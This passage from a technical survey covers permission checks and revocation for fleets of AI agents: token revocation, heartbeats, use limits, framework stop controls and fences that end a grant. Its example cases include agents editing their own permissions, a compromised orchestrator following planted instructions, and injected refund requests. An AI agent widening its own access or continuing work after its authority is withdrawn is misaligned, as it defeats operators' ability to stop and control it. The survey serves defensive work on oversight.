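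A company can also divide actions by risk. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which agents can read freely and edit files in the user's project folders. They need approval to submit a job or to write anywhere else in the user's home folder. The developers added the restriction on writing because an agent could otherwise edit its own settings and change its permissions.

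An agent shouldn't have to stop working while it waits for a person to approve an action. South describes a standard called CIBA, which sends the approval request to the person's phone or another device while the agent continues with other work. The gate then has to hold back any related actions the agent has started in parallel.

### Is a check on every call too slow?

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that checking every call could become a bottleneck. A firewall can apply a fixed rule in microseconds, but a check that considers the task, the delegation chain and the origin of each parameter may take tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

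Several preprints report the delays their own systems add. *aiAuthZ* (2026) and *AgentWall* (2026) apply fixed rules. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) compares a cloud service with a program on the agent's own machine. *CATP* waits until each record is safely on disk, and *Governed MCP* (2026) uses a language model to classify each call. Each agent in the example makes one call every five seconds, so each delay can be expressed as a share of those five seconds.

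| System | Time for one check | Share of five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| *aiAuthZ* | 0.006 to 0.030 ms | Under 0.001% |
| *AgentWall* | 0.2 ms on average | 0.004% |
| *Before the Tool Call*, cloud service | 53 ms median, without the network trip | 1.1% |
| *CATP* | 85 ms median | 1.7% |
| *Before the Tool Call*, local program | 174 ms median | 3.5% |
| *Governed MCP* | 358 ms | 7.2% |

The systems ran on different hardware and did different amounts of work, and *AgentWall* used only a handful of test cases. Still, the delay seems to depend more on how permissions are checked than on whether they are checked at all. The local program was slower than the cloud service mainly because it started a new Python process for every check. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) found that its checks took less than a millisecond for local tools, while adding a language model took another 150 to 500 milliseconds.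 Even the slowest check in the table would delay an agent only slightly, since tool calls typically take 200 milliseconds to several seconds.

Throughput is a more serious problem. *Governed MCP* can check about 2.8 calls a second on one machine, so the example would need 29 machines. *CATP* manages about 4.3, partly because it waits for the disk. *Authenticated Workflows* writes its records in the background, which is faster but could lose the latest ones in a crash. It is more practical to apply fixed rules to every call and use a language model only for the few that need judgement. If 1% of calls went to the model, one machine could handle the resulting 0.8 checks a second.

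*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that an attacker could overload the slower check by provoking many borderline calls. The software that sorts calls by risk could also make mistakes. If everything goes through one decision point, an outage there could halt the fleet.

A gateway can also save time by storing a decision and reusing it. *Faramesh* (2026) treats a stored decision as valid only while the policy and the relevant facts stay the same. This works well for a worker that reads the same folder a hundred times, but it doesn't help with a shared budget, where every purchase by any agent changes the total. A gateway that reuses a stored decision without checking for changes may also keep allowing a worker's calls after the company has withdrawn the worker's permission.

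## How quickly can an agent's access be withdrawn?

Suppose the security team notices at 14:05 that worker `7f41c09e` is changing account numbers, and decides to cut it off. The worker's token doesn't expire until 14:12:10. If the code repository checks only the token's signature and expiry time, it will keep accepting the token for another seven minutes and ten seconds. At one call every five seconds, the worker can make 86 more calls.

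The exposure window is the longest time a withdrawn credential can keep working. For this token it is ten minutes, because the team might have withdrawn access just after the token server issued the token.

The delay arises because a token is a copy of an earlier decision. The token server approved the worker's permission to change the billing code at 14:02:10, and revoking that permission on the server later doesn't alter the copy. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares this with processors that keep their own copies of data from shared memory. When one processor changes the data, the others have to discard or refresh their copies, and hardware designers have developed several ways to do this. Services that accept tokens need something similar, and the available methods differ in speed and in how much traffic they create.

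### Revoking a token at the issuer

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard way to withdraw an OAuth token. The client sends the token back to the server that issued it, and the server checks that the token belongs to that client, invalidates it and confirms. If the server replies that it is temporarily unavailable, the client must assume that the token still works.

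The standard covers cases such as a person logging out or uninstalling an application, so the request comes from the client that holds the token. A worker following planted instructions is unlikely to request that its own token be revoked. The standard also lets the server invalidate tokens to deal with a threat, but it doesn't define how a security team would ask for this, so the company needs an administrator's function on its token server for revoking them.

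A revoked token becomes invalid immediately in principle, although Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that the revocation may reach some servers before others. The delay depends more on the kind of token. Some tokens are only references that a service has to look up at the issuer, so the first lookup after the revocation fails. Others, like the sample token for worker `7f41c09e`, contain everything the service needs to make its decision, so it has no reason to contact the issuer and may never be notified of the revocation. For these self-contained tokens, the standard suggests either a separate connection between the issuer and the service or a short lifetime.

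Long-running clients often also hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential they exchange for new access tokens. If the company revokes only the worker's access token, the worker may be able to get another. If it revokes only the refresh token, the current access token may work until it expires. The standard requires servers to support revocation of refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens, so the company has to check what its own server does.

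### Asking the issuer, or reading its list

A service can also check a token with its issuer before accepting a call. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a protocol in which the service sends the token to the issuer, which returns whether the token is active. If the issuer can't determine the token's state, it should return that the token is inactive. This shortens the exposure window to about the time one check takes.

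The example fleet would send the issuer 80 queries a second. Richer allows services to reduce this load by storing and reusing answers, but a service that keeps answers for 30 seconds may accept a token for up to 30 seconds after it is revoked. In this fleet, storing answers for 30 seconds would remove only half to two-thirds of the queries, because a worker that spreads its calls evenly over three services calls each one about once every 15 seconds.

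Alternatively, the issuer can publish a list of withdrawn credentials for services to download, as issuers of web certificates have long done. The Bitstring Status List, a newer format from the World Wide Web Consortium, assigns each credential one bit in a string, and the issuer changes that bit to revoke the credential. With one-hour tokens for three services per worker, the example fleet has about 7,200 unexpired tokens at a time, so a string with one bit for each is 900 bytes long.

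The number of downloads depends on how many services fetch the list, not on how many calls the agents make. If each of the 12 services fetches it every 30 seconds, the issuer receives one request every 2.5 seconds. The exposure window is the time between downloads plus the time the issuer takes to update the list. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) puts the window for this format at "seconds–min" in one comparison and at up to an hour in another, so a company needs to know how often its own services fetch the list.

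### Pushed signals

The issuer can notify services as soon as it withdraws a credential, instead of waiting for them to ask. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a standard for such notifications. The issuer can push each message to a receiver, or the receiver can poll, checking regularly for waiting messages. South expects the framework to spread revocations in near real time. The exposure window is then the time the message takes to arrive, if it reaches every place that accepts the credential.

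Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They divide a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records it.
2. The issuer queues a message.
3. A receiver acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver checks and stores it.
5. Every gateway that the receiver serves starts refusing the credential and confirms this.
6. No forbidden change happens through any of those gateways during a set period.

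Their test used 16 machines in Amazon's cloud. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent each revocation to two receivers, and each receiver passed it on to four gateways. The researchers ended a session in Keycloak and then sent 225 calls through the gateways. With everything working, the gateways refused all of them. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its four gateways accepted all 112 calls they received, and every call changed a file or a database.

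The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and in another 30 on a second set of machines. When the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused every call again. The proportion, 112 of 225, reflects only how the researchers assigned calls to gateways, not how often such a fault occurs in practice.

Liu and colleagues also tested the fault on a working agent with ten tasks, running each task twice. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more calls, all of which the gateways refused. When the revocation reached only storage, the agent made 344 more calls and 145 changes. The agent rarely completed its tasks in any condition, so the results are weak evidence about normal work, but they show that an agent will keep making calls if nothing refuses them.

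Adding polling doesn't necessarily repair a failed push. Once a receiver has acknowledged a pushed message, Keycloak treats it as delivered and no longer offers it to a receiver that polls. As a remedy, Liu and colleagues suggest that gateways return receipts. In the example, the company's dashboard should show a credential as revoked only when every service that accepts it has confirmed the revocation, not when the token server has sent its messages.

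### Short-lived credentials

If credentials are short-lived, the company can withdraw an agent's access without notifying services. The token server stops renewing the agent's credential, which soon expires. The exposure window can last the credential's full lifetime, or slightly longer if a service's clock runs slow.

Programs usually renew a credential well before it expires. A worker that renews its five-minute credential after two and a half minutes has another two and a half minutes to retry if the token server doesn't respond. But its newest credential then has between 150 and 300 seconds left, so a revocation at a random moment leaves the worker with an average of 225 seconds of access, three-quarters of the credential's lifetime.

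The cost is the renewal traffic. For N agents whose credentials last L seconds, renewal at half-life requires

N ÷ (L / 2) renewals a second.

With five-minute credentials, 400 agents need about 2.7 renewals a second, and a fleet of 30,000, like Anthropic's, needs 200. Cutting the lifetime to 40 seconds raises the rates to 20 and 1,500 a second. If each agent has a separate token for each of its three services, all four rates triple.

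The token server also has to be set to refuse renewal. With SPIRE, for instance, a worker keeps receiving fresh certificates until the company removes or changes its entry. South similarly distinguishes revoking an agent's credentials from de-provisioning the agent, which means permanently deleting its identity and all its entitlements. An agent that loses its credentials but keeps its registration remains a dormant threat. If 400 workers share one entry, though, deleting it stops all of them from renewing their certificates.

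### Limits on the number of uses

A ten-minute window means something different for a person than for a program. Parakhin assumes that a person makes about one request a second, so a 60-second delay allows 60 unauthorised requests. A system making 10,000 calls a second could make 600,000 in the same time. If an agent makes v calls a second and the exposure window is W seconds, the number D of calls it can make after a revocation satisfies

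D ≤ v × W.

Pushed signals, periodic checks and fixed lifetimes all follow this formula, each with its own W. The exception is a credential that allows a fixed number of calls, n. When the agent has used them up, it must ask for a new credential, and the server refuses if the company has revoked its access. At the moment of revocation, the agent has at most n calls left on the credential it holds, so

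D ≤ n,

however fast it works. South had already suggested limits of this kind in 2025, because time limits suit fast agents badly.

Parakhin, a data engineer at Okta, which sells identity services, tested the model in a simulation that measures time in ticks. In the scenario behind the paper's main result, a single agent updates customer records at 100 operations a tick, and the company revokes the agent's access at the start. Another scenario involves a chain of payment agents at a bank, and a third involves a group of agents that suddenly speed up, which triggers an automatic revocation. The table shows the average number of unauthorised operations in ten runs.

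| Method | Customer records | Bank | Sudden speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate push | 500 | 14.9 | 108.0 |
| Periodic check with the issuer | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| Fixed lifetime | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| Limit on uses | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

The customer record figures follow from the settings. A push takes five ticks to arrive, so the figure is 100 × 5 = 500. A credential lasts 60 ticks, so the figure is 100 × 60 = 6,000. The use limit is 50. All ten runs gave identical results because nothing in the scenario was random. The simulation confirms that the program carries out the formulas, but it is not independent evidence for them.

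The figure of 2,400 for the periodic check is based on a simulated agent that checked only every 23 ticks, although Parakhin calls the method "check-on-use". A service that asked the issuer before each call would allow far fewer. The calculation also adds one tick for the network, but the scenario specifies five, which would have given 2,800.

The ranking changes with other settings, as Parakhin acknowledges. At the bank, the use limit did slightly worse than the fixed lifetime, because the revocation came at tick 100 and the credentials were due to expire at tick 120. In the speed-up scenario, the periodic check did best because the next check came about two ticks after the revocation, while a push took ten. The fixed lifetime in that scenario was 3,000 ticks, ten times as long as the simulation, so no credential expired.

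A use limit allows fewer calls than a time limit only if

n < v × W.

In the customer-records scenario, v × W is 6,000, so a use limit of 50 is far stricter. A worker in the example makes 0.2 calls a second, or 720 an hour, so a use limit improves on a one-hour token only if it is below 720. The limit has to be below 60 to improve on a five-minute token and below eight to improve on a 40-second window. Parakhin recommends use limits for agents that make more than about ten calls a second, which is 50 times the rate of these workers.

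Renewals add about one request for every n calls, where n is the call limit. A limit of 50 means 2% more requests, or 1.6 renewals a second for the 400 workers, and a limit of ten means 10% more.

Enforcing a use limit also requires counting each use. In the simulation, each agent keeps its own count and asks for a new credential when the count reaches zero. A misbehaving agent might not do this, so in a real fleet the gateway or the services would have to keep the count. Services that accept the same credential need a shared total. Parakhin's limit applies to each credential separately, so a worker that instead has one credential for each of its three services can make 150 calls after a revocation.

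The limit does not restrict which calls the agent makes. Parakhin notes that a compromised agent could choose the most damaging n operations, and one deletion may be enough. If the limit had no expiry date, a thief could also keep a stolen credential for months and then use the remaining calls. Combining the two limits prevents this, since the agent can then make at most the smaller of n and v × W calls.

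### Heartbeats

Deochake works at SentinelOne, which sells security software, and designed credentials that stop working when the agent that started their holder stops. The parent, such as an orchestrator, regularly signs a short message called a heartbeat. A worker has to show a recent heartbeat along with its own credential:

1. When the orchestrator starts a worker, it derives the worker's key from its own and issues a credential tied to its heartbeat key.
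2. Every ten seconds, the orchestrator signs the number of the current ten-second interval and sends this heartbeat to its workers.
3. When a worker calls a service, the service sends it a random number. The worker signs that number together with the latest heartbeat.
4. The service compares the heartbeat's interval with its own clock and rejects the call if the heartbeat is too old. It then checks the orchestrator's signature, the link between the worker's credential and that orchestrator, and the worker's signature.

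The service needs only a clock and the orchestrator's public key, which it must already have, so it doesn't contact an issuer during the call. The operator can stop the whole group by shutting down the orchestrator, without having to reach the workers or the services.

The exposure window W_z is at most

W_z ≤ W_max + Δ_h + ε,

where W_max is the greatest age at which a service still accepts a heartbeat, Δ_h is the time between heartbeats, and ε is the largest difference between the clocks. The extra interval appears because services count age in whole intervals. With a maximum age of 30 seconds and an interval of ten, the window is 40 seconds if the clocks agree. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds with these settings.

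The largest test of a hierarchy used tighter settings, with a bound of 20 seconds. It had 49 agents on four levels: one at the top, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 subworkers. After Deochake killed the top agent, services refused the other 48 within 16.0 seconds.

Another test used five workers running a real language model. After their orchestrator stopped, workers with one-hour tokens made 175 more tool calls in the 44.7 seconds before the test ended. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. Deochake also told a worker to ignore authentication errors and keep going. It tried ten more calls, but the service refused them all, so the control doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

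The checks take little time. Creating and verifying a heartbeat and a proof took 0.26 milliseconds in total, and the whole system lengthened a set of agent tasks by 0.71%. The orchestrator signs one heartbeat for all its workers, and sending it to 400 of them every ten seconds uses less than 7 kilobytes of bandwidth a second.

This design depends on keeping the orchestrator's heartbeat key secret. A thief who copies the key can produce valid heartbeats after the orchestrator has stopped. The company then has to tell every service to reject the key, although heartbeats were supposed to make such messages unnecessary. Deochake therefore assumes that the key stays in secure hardware. As with Ganesan's design, malware on the orchestrator's machine might still be able to request signatures, so the operator may have to shut down the machine as well as the agent.

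The bound also depends on the accuracy of each service's clock. If the clock runs 30 seconds slow, the bound rises from 40 to 70 seconds, and a larger error breaks the guarantee. A fast clock makes the service reject valid heartbeats.

Stopping a single worker is harder than stopping the group. Deochake proposes that the orchestrator leave that worker out when it sends heartbeats. But all workers share the same heartbeat, and the excluded worker's credential is still tied to the same orchestrator, so that worker could continue if another passed it the heartbeat. A list of blocked workers at each service would close the gap, but the services would again need updates.

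Heartbeats can also fail to arrive. In a simulation with 10% of messages lost, services wrongly refused 0.15% of calls from legitimate workers. Sending some heartbeats in advance reduced this to 0.01%. It also lengthens the exposure window, because heartbeats signed for future intervals remain usable after the orchestrator stops.

### The 400 agents compared

Suppose the company withdraws access from all 400 workers at once, at the worst possible moment, and they keep making 80 calls a second. Suppose also that each worker has one credential and that the issuer updates the published list immediately. The table gives the most calls the workers could make after the withdrawal.

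| Method | Most calls per worker | Most calls by the fleet | Routine load |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour tokens | 720 | 288,000 | 0.2 renewals a second |
| Five-minute tokens | 60 | 24,000 | 2.7 renewals a second |
| 50 uses per credential | 50 | 20,000 | 1.6 renewals a second |
| Heartbeats, 40-second window | 8 | 3,200 | One signature every ten seconds |
| List that services fetch every 30 seconds | 6 | 2,400 | 0.4 downloads a second |

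Deochake claims a 90-fold reduction in the exposure window, from 3,600 seconds with a one-hour token to 40 seconds with heartbeats. The preprint also uses a baseline of 300-second certificates, against which the reduction is 7.5-fold. Tokens that lasted 40 seconds would give the same window as heartbeats, but the fleet would need 20 renewals a second. The stronger argument for heartbeats is that they achieve a short window with little traffic, and still enforce it when a service can't reach the issuer.

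A conventional revocation list works about as well for a fleet whose services all belong to one company and have a reliable connection. It can also be used to revoke a single agent's access. Its weakness is that a service that stops receiving updates must either rely on an outdated list or refuse every agent.

A worker stuck in a loop may call far more often than the normal once every five seconds. At ten times the normal speed, the fleet could make 32,000 calls within the 40-second heartbeat window, but a limit of 50 uses would hold it to 20,000. The use limit becomes stricter than the heartbeat window once a worker exceeds 1.25 calls a second. A use limit is therefore worth adding to protect against sudden bursts, even if a time limit is stricter at normal speed.

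All these windows start when the company acts, and Deochake points out that total exposure also includes the time taken to detect the problem. In July, OpenAI's responders began to stop the evaluation about five and a half hours after a monitoring alert. At the example's pace, 400 agents would make nearly 1.6 million calls in that time, more than five times as many as they could make afterwards with one-hour tokens. A company that takes hours to decide gains little from cutting its window from five minutes to 40 seconds.

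### Chains of offline tokens

Revocation is hardest when agents have narrowed tokens themselves, as macaroons and Biscuits allow. South calls revocation a "largely unsolved" problem in delegation and finds it harder with such tokens, because there is no clear way to promptly revoke access down a chain of agents that may already have passed their authority on.

Withdrawing the whole chain is comparatively simple if every service checks a list of revoked identifiers. Each macaroon the orchestrator derives contains the identifier of the original, so a service that finds this identifier on the list can refuse them all. But this stops all 400 workers. To stop only worker `7f41c09e`, the company has to identify that worker's macaroon, which the issuer has never seen. The orchestrator may have kept a record, but it could be the agent that has gone wrong.

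Biscuits raise another difficulty because any service with the issuer's public key can verify them. A service could refuse every token that contains a particular block, but someone must know which block to list and get the list to every service that accepts the tokens. When a chain crosses into another company, the issuer may not know which services those are.

Pushed signals have the same problem. South also mentions OpenID Provider Commands, which let an identity provider tell a service to end a particular account's session. This works when the service can match the token to an account that both have on record. A subworker three steps down the chain may have no such account.

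South's fallback is to limit the damage in advance by capping the number of uses. For offline tokens, this works only if the service counts uses across all copies. A caveat requiring confirmation from the staff directory would also help, because the whole chain fails once the directory stops confirming and the last proof expires. But the workers would then have to contact the directory regularly, so they lose part of the advantage of working offline.

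Deochake's heartbeats, which came after South's paper, address part of the problem. An orchestrator can create workers without contacting an issuer, and all their descendants lose access when the orchestrator stops. The design still has no secure way to exclude one worker, and the only evidence for it is a preprint by its inventor.

Online systems avoid much of the difficulty. Zhu and Wang's ledger can block a copy and all its descendants because every action passes through it. With token exchange, the token server can record which tokens derive from which. South accepts that exchange adds delay but thinks it makes revocation simpler. The example fleet could use exchange for its workers and let them narrow tokens offline only for their own subworkers. If the workers' tokens expire after five minutes, any tokens derived from them will expire by then too, even if nobody knows they exist.

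## Does withdrawing access stop the work?

Suppose worker `7f41c09e` finishes a new version of the billing code at 14:04 and puts a request to release it in the deployment queue. At 14:05 the security team decides to stop the worker. The orchestrator acknowledges that it has cancelled the task, and the worker's process exits. The token server revokes the worker's token, and all 12 services confirm that they now refuse it. At 14:09 the deployment service reaches the request and deploys the new code.

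All those confirmations were accurate. The deployment service used its own credential, and nothing made it check whether the worker still had permission. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a worker leaves behind a queued message and a reservation. Zhu and Wang want a company to establish quiescence, the state in which a withdrawn grant can cause no further effect, even through queued, delegated or scheduled work. Quiescence concerns one grant, so the rest of the fleet can stay busy. A fleet with no running processes may not be quiescent, because a scheduled job could still start overnight.

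The usual signals don't establish that the work has stopped. An acknowledged cancellation shows only that a program received the request. In the Model Context Protocol and in A2A, a protocol agents use to give one another tasks, the remote side attempts to cancel but doesn't guarantee that all the work has ended. After a process exits, work it started elsewhere may still be running, and revoking a token doesn't cancel a job that a service has already accepted.

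### What can carry authority onward

Zhu and Wang use the word "carrier" for anything that can hold, pass on or use authority. A worker in the example could leave several behind:

| Carrier | How it can act after the worker stops | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Queued message | Another program reads it later and does the work | The program checks the grant before acting, and reports what happened to each message |
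| Scheduled job or retry | A timer starts it | Somebody removes the schedule and stops any run it has already started |
| Callback | An outside service contacts an address that the worker registered | The program at that address refuses calls made under the withdrawn grant |
| Derived token | A subworker uses a token that came from the worker's | Services refuse every token that depends on the grant |
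| Reservation | A service has set something aside and completes the transaction later | The service checks the grant again before it commits |
| Child agent | It continues with its own process and credential | Its host confirms that the task has ended and lists any children it started |

Schedules are easy to overlook, because there may be no job running when somebody checks. A reservation can still go through after access is withdrawn, because the service may check the worker's token when it sets the money or machine aside, but not when it completes the transaction.

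### Stop controls in six agent frameworks

Work can also continue inside the program that someone is trying to stop. Many developers build agents with a framework, a library that runs the model's loop and provides controls for approval, cancellation and timeouts. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Khan, an independent researcher, compared them with four guarantees:

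- While a person is considering a request for approval, no action that needs approval takes effect.
- An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
- When a paused run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
- Once the caller learns that a run has stopped, through cancellation or a timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

The frameworks' developers don't formally make these guarantees. Khan infers them from the names of the controls and from documentation such as LangGraph's, which describes the approval feature as a way to "pause graph execution".

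The basic tests used no language model. Each was a small program with a tool that recorded when it acted. In all five frameworks with an approval gate, a parallel action ran while approval was pending, so a rejection came too late to prevent it. CrewAI has no approval gate because it asks for feedback only after a tool has run.

This happens because a framework may run several branches of a task in one step, and a request for approval suspends only its own branch. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph to find out which actions ran during the pause. All 577 actions in the same step as the request did. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions placed behind the request. The danger is that a developer puts an action in the same step as the request, expecting the whole run to pause.

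Cancellation failed in some form in all six frameworks. In the five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread could still act after the caller had learned of the cancellation. In LangGraph.js, this happened even without a separate thread. When resumed after a pause for approval, both versions of LangGraph also repeated an action from before the pause, whereas three other frameworks kept a record of completed work and didn't repeat it. OpenAI's framework avoids one timeout problem by not allowing a timeout on a tool that it can't interrupt.

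Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran each one 300 times across three tasks. A consequential action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model. But the tasks were already known to trigger the problem, and the test program placed the consequential action on a branch beside the approval request. The result mainly measures how often a model requests several actions at once, because the action took effect during the pause in every run where the model did so.

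On ordinary benchmark tasks, the models mostly requested changes one at a time. Khan examined 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude used tools on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. In 71 of those turns, a model requested an action that would need approval, but it never requested a harmless lookup in the same turn. GPT-4o combined two or more changes in nine of its 52 such turns, and Claude never did. Khan calls the gap latent because the framework would let a parallel action through, but these models seldom requested one.

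How soon the gap has an effect depends on the task. On five tasks that each called for two changes, such as deploying software and notifying somebody, GPT-4o requested both changes at once in all 500 runs. Such tasks aren't unusual, since 60 of τ-bench's 165 reference solutions need at least two changes. Planted instructions can also cause simultaneous requests. When a customer's message told the agent to issue a refund, GPT-4o requested the refund together with some lookups in 95 of 100 runs, while Claude did so in seven. A fleet that runs many branches by design can't rely on its models to make requests one at a time.

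### A gate outside the agent

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that must admit every effect before it happens. The tool submits the name of the run, a key that identifies the action, and whether the action needs approval. It acts only if the gate releases the action. The gate applies these rules in order:

1. If somebody has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
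3. If a person has rejected this action, refuse it.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

Approving a held action releases it, unless somebody has already cancelled the run. A hold delays only that action, so other branches can keep reading and calculating.

The key must stay the same when the framework repeats an action, just as an identifier for a payment request must. A key such as `refund:order-812` stays the same across attempts. If each attempt used a new key, the gate could release the refund twice.

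With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked. The gate also blocked every failure Khan had found in the six frameworks, provided the action went through it. The frameworks behaved as before, but a branch that should have paused could now only submit its action to the gate and wait.

In a test of 20 τ-bench episodes, the gate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each write and didn't refuse any legitimate one. In a separate speed test, the gate saved each decision to disk before answering, so that its decisions would survive a crash. It admitted about 12,000 actions a second with 128 clients submitting at once, but a single client managed only 124 a second because it had to wait about ten milliseconds for each answer. The example fleet makes 80 calls a second in total, and its reads don't have to go through the gate.

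Like any gateway, SoundGate works only if every effect passes through it. Khan therefore also tested operating-system rules that block a tool's process from connecting over the network to anything except the gate. Under these rules, a tool that a developer forgot to connect to the gate fails with an error, which somebody is likely to notice. Shared files and messages between programs on the same machine need separate restrictions.

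Such a gate would have prevented the deployment at 14:09 only if the deployment service had submitted its action to the gate, under the name of the worker's run. If the gate had handled only the worker's request to add a message to the queue, it would have released that request at 14:04, before anyone had cancelled the run.

### Ending a grant at every service

Zhu and Wang have a procedure for stopping everything that depends on one grant, across any number of services. Each grant has an epoch, a number that increases whenever the company ends the current period of authority. Tokens, messages and jobs record the grant and epoch they depend on. If the company wants to end epoch 3 of a grant, it proceeds as follows:

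1. **End the epoch.** A central ledger marks epoch 3 as ended. In the same step, it fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages that agents have already sent under epoch 3.
2. **Stop new issuance.** From that moment, the issuer refuses to create, pass on or widen any authority under epoch 3. Work that already has authority can continue for now.
3. **Install a fence at every service.** A fence is a rule that refuses any further action under epoch 3, and each service enters it in its own log. For each relevant action that the service accepted before the fence, it writes a receipt.
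4. **Account for what remains.** Every carrier must have ended, lost its ability to cause effects, received a receipt for an action accepted before the fence, or moved to another valid grant.
5. **Account for messages in transit.** For every message on the ledger's list, there must be a record that a service accepted it, refused it or let it expire.
6. **Report the result.** It can be "stopped", "not stopped" or "unknown".

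Two services could each truthfully report an empty queue while a message was travelling between them, which is why messages need a step of their own. Let T be the ledger's list of message identifiers, S the identifiers that services report having sent, and A those for which they report an outcome. The result can be "stopped" only if

S = T = A,

with one outcome for each message. Comparing totals wouldn't be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

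If the company knows of any live work under epoch 3, the result is "not stopped", even if other evidence is missing. If it knows of none but a service hasn't answered or has given conflicting answers, the result is "unknown". Waiting longer never turns "unknown" into "stopped". A service that can neither list its pending work nor install a fence keeps the result at "unknown".

Zhu and Wang prove that a "stopped" result is correct under certain assumptions, mainly that the list of services is complete, every relevant action meets a fence, and the services' records are genuine.

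The researchers also ran 17 test cases, all with the expected outcome. The most informative cases compared three ways of stopping a worker that had already scheduled an action. The action still took effect in both cases where the controller only cancelled the task, and in the one case where it ended the epoch without installing a fence. When the controller ended the epoch and installed a fence, the service refused the action in both cases tested. It also refused after a restart, and when a process tried to use an old copy of the ledger. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 records that the researchers had altered.

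Zhu and Wang tested the program with local stand-ins for real providers, and each "effect" was an entry in a log. The results show that the program follows its rules, but not that a commercial queue, payment service or code host could install the fences and supply the receipts.

Liu and colleagues' test of Keycloak and its gateways supports requiring evidence from every service. They compared ways of declaring a revocation complete in eight cases. Declaring it complete once the receivers reported storing it was wrong in seven cases, and waiting for every gateway to confirm it was still wrong in five. Their full monitor made no false declarations, because it also checks files and databases for forbidden changes, and a late confirmation can't erase a violation it has already recorded. Its result covers only the gateways, calls and time period that the company lists beforehand.

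### Workers shared by two tasks

Suppose two orchestrators, `a20d` and `b71e`, use the same testing agent. The company withdraws its grant to `a20d`. If it revokes everything below that grant, the testing agent stops, and so does its valid work for `b71e`.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose revoking only those agents that have no other source of authority. Liu and Yu also worked on the Keycloak test. They draw the fleet as a graph G, in which each agent is a point and each grant is an arrow from the giver to the receiver. Let reach(G) be the set of agents that a chain of valid grants connects to a trusted starting point, such as a person. If the company withdraws grant e, the agents that should lose access are

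T = reach(G) \ reach(G without e),

which means those that had a valid chain before the withdrawal and have none afterwards. The testing agent still has a chain through `b71e`, so it stays. A worker that only `a20d` had started loses access.

In a replay of workflows built with LangGraph, a shared agent still had another valid chain in 320 cases. The agent kept its access in all 320 with this method, and in none when everything below the grant was revoked. Liu and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves and repeated each of 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times, so the figures don't show how common shared agents are in real fleets. The calculation takes about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents. Checking the signed evidence takes nearly half a second, but a service does this once for each revocation, not on every call.

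A company that withdraws several grants at once has to calculate their combined effect. If it withdraws the testing agent's grants from both `a20d` and `b71e` but considers each separately, it finds each time that the other grant still supports the agent, and revokes nothing. In nearly 40,000 sets of withdrawals on randomly generated graphs, separate calculations missed at least one agent about 21% of the time. This is most likely to matter in an emergency, when the company may be shutting down several orchestrators at once.

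The rule assumes that any one surviving chain is enough. That would be wrong for an agent that needs approval from two people, which should stop when either withdraws. The rule also needs changes if the two chains give different rights. Suppose `a20d` let the testing agent empty the test database and `b71e` only let it read the database. The agent should keep working but lose the right to empty the database. Liu and colleagues also leave the delivery of revocations to other systems.

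Keeping the worker creates another problem, because it may still have jobs from the withdrawn task. The testing agent could take a job that `a20d` had put in its queue and run it with the access it has from `b71e`, so the withdrawn task's work would continue despite the withdrawal.

Zhu and Wang therefore record which grant each job depends on, not just which grants the worker has. A job from `a20d` can continue only if another current grant authorises it by itself. The system must make a new decision under that grant, without changing the job or widening its effects, and issue a single-use receipt. A job that needed both grants must stop. In the example, the testing agent can finish its tests for `b71e`, but the jobs from `a20d` stop unless the grant to `b71e` covers them too.

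### Stopping the 400 agents

Suppose that all 400 workers depend on one engineer's request, and that the security team discovers at 14:05 that their orchestrator has been following planted instructions. The company has given the request its own grant, now in epoch 3, and uses Zhu and Wang's procedure. With invented times and events, the stop might go like this:

| Time | Events | Result |
|---|---|---|
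| 14:05:00 | The ledger ends epoch 3. The token server stops issuing tokens under it, so the orchestrator can't obtain access for any more workers. | Not stopped |
| 14:05:03 | Eleven services have installed the fence. The deployment service has refused the message that was waiting in its queue. The build system reports a nightly release scheduled under epoch 3, and the package registry doesn't answer. | Not stopped |
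| 14:05:40 | An engineer deletes the schedule. The registry still doesn't answer. | Unknown |
| 14:08:10 | The registry installs the fence and reports two packages that it accepted before then. Every message has an outcome. | Stopped |

The company needs only 12 fences, because each one refuses a whole epoch rather than individual workers. In the first three seconds, the workers can still make up to 240 calls. The registry is exposed for three minutes and ten seconds, and could receive nearly 1,270 calls in that time if the fleet spreads its calls evenly. The company should therefore also kill the 400 processes immediately, even though their exit doesn't prove that the work has stopped.

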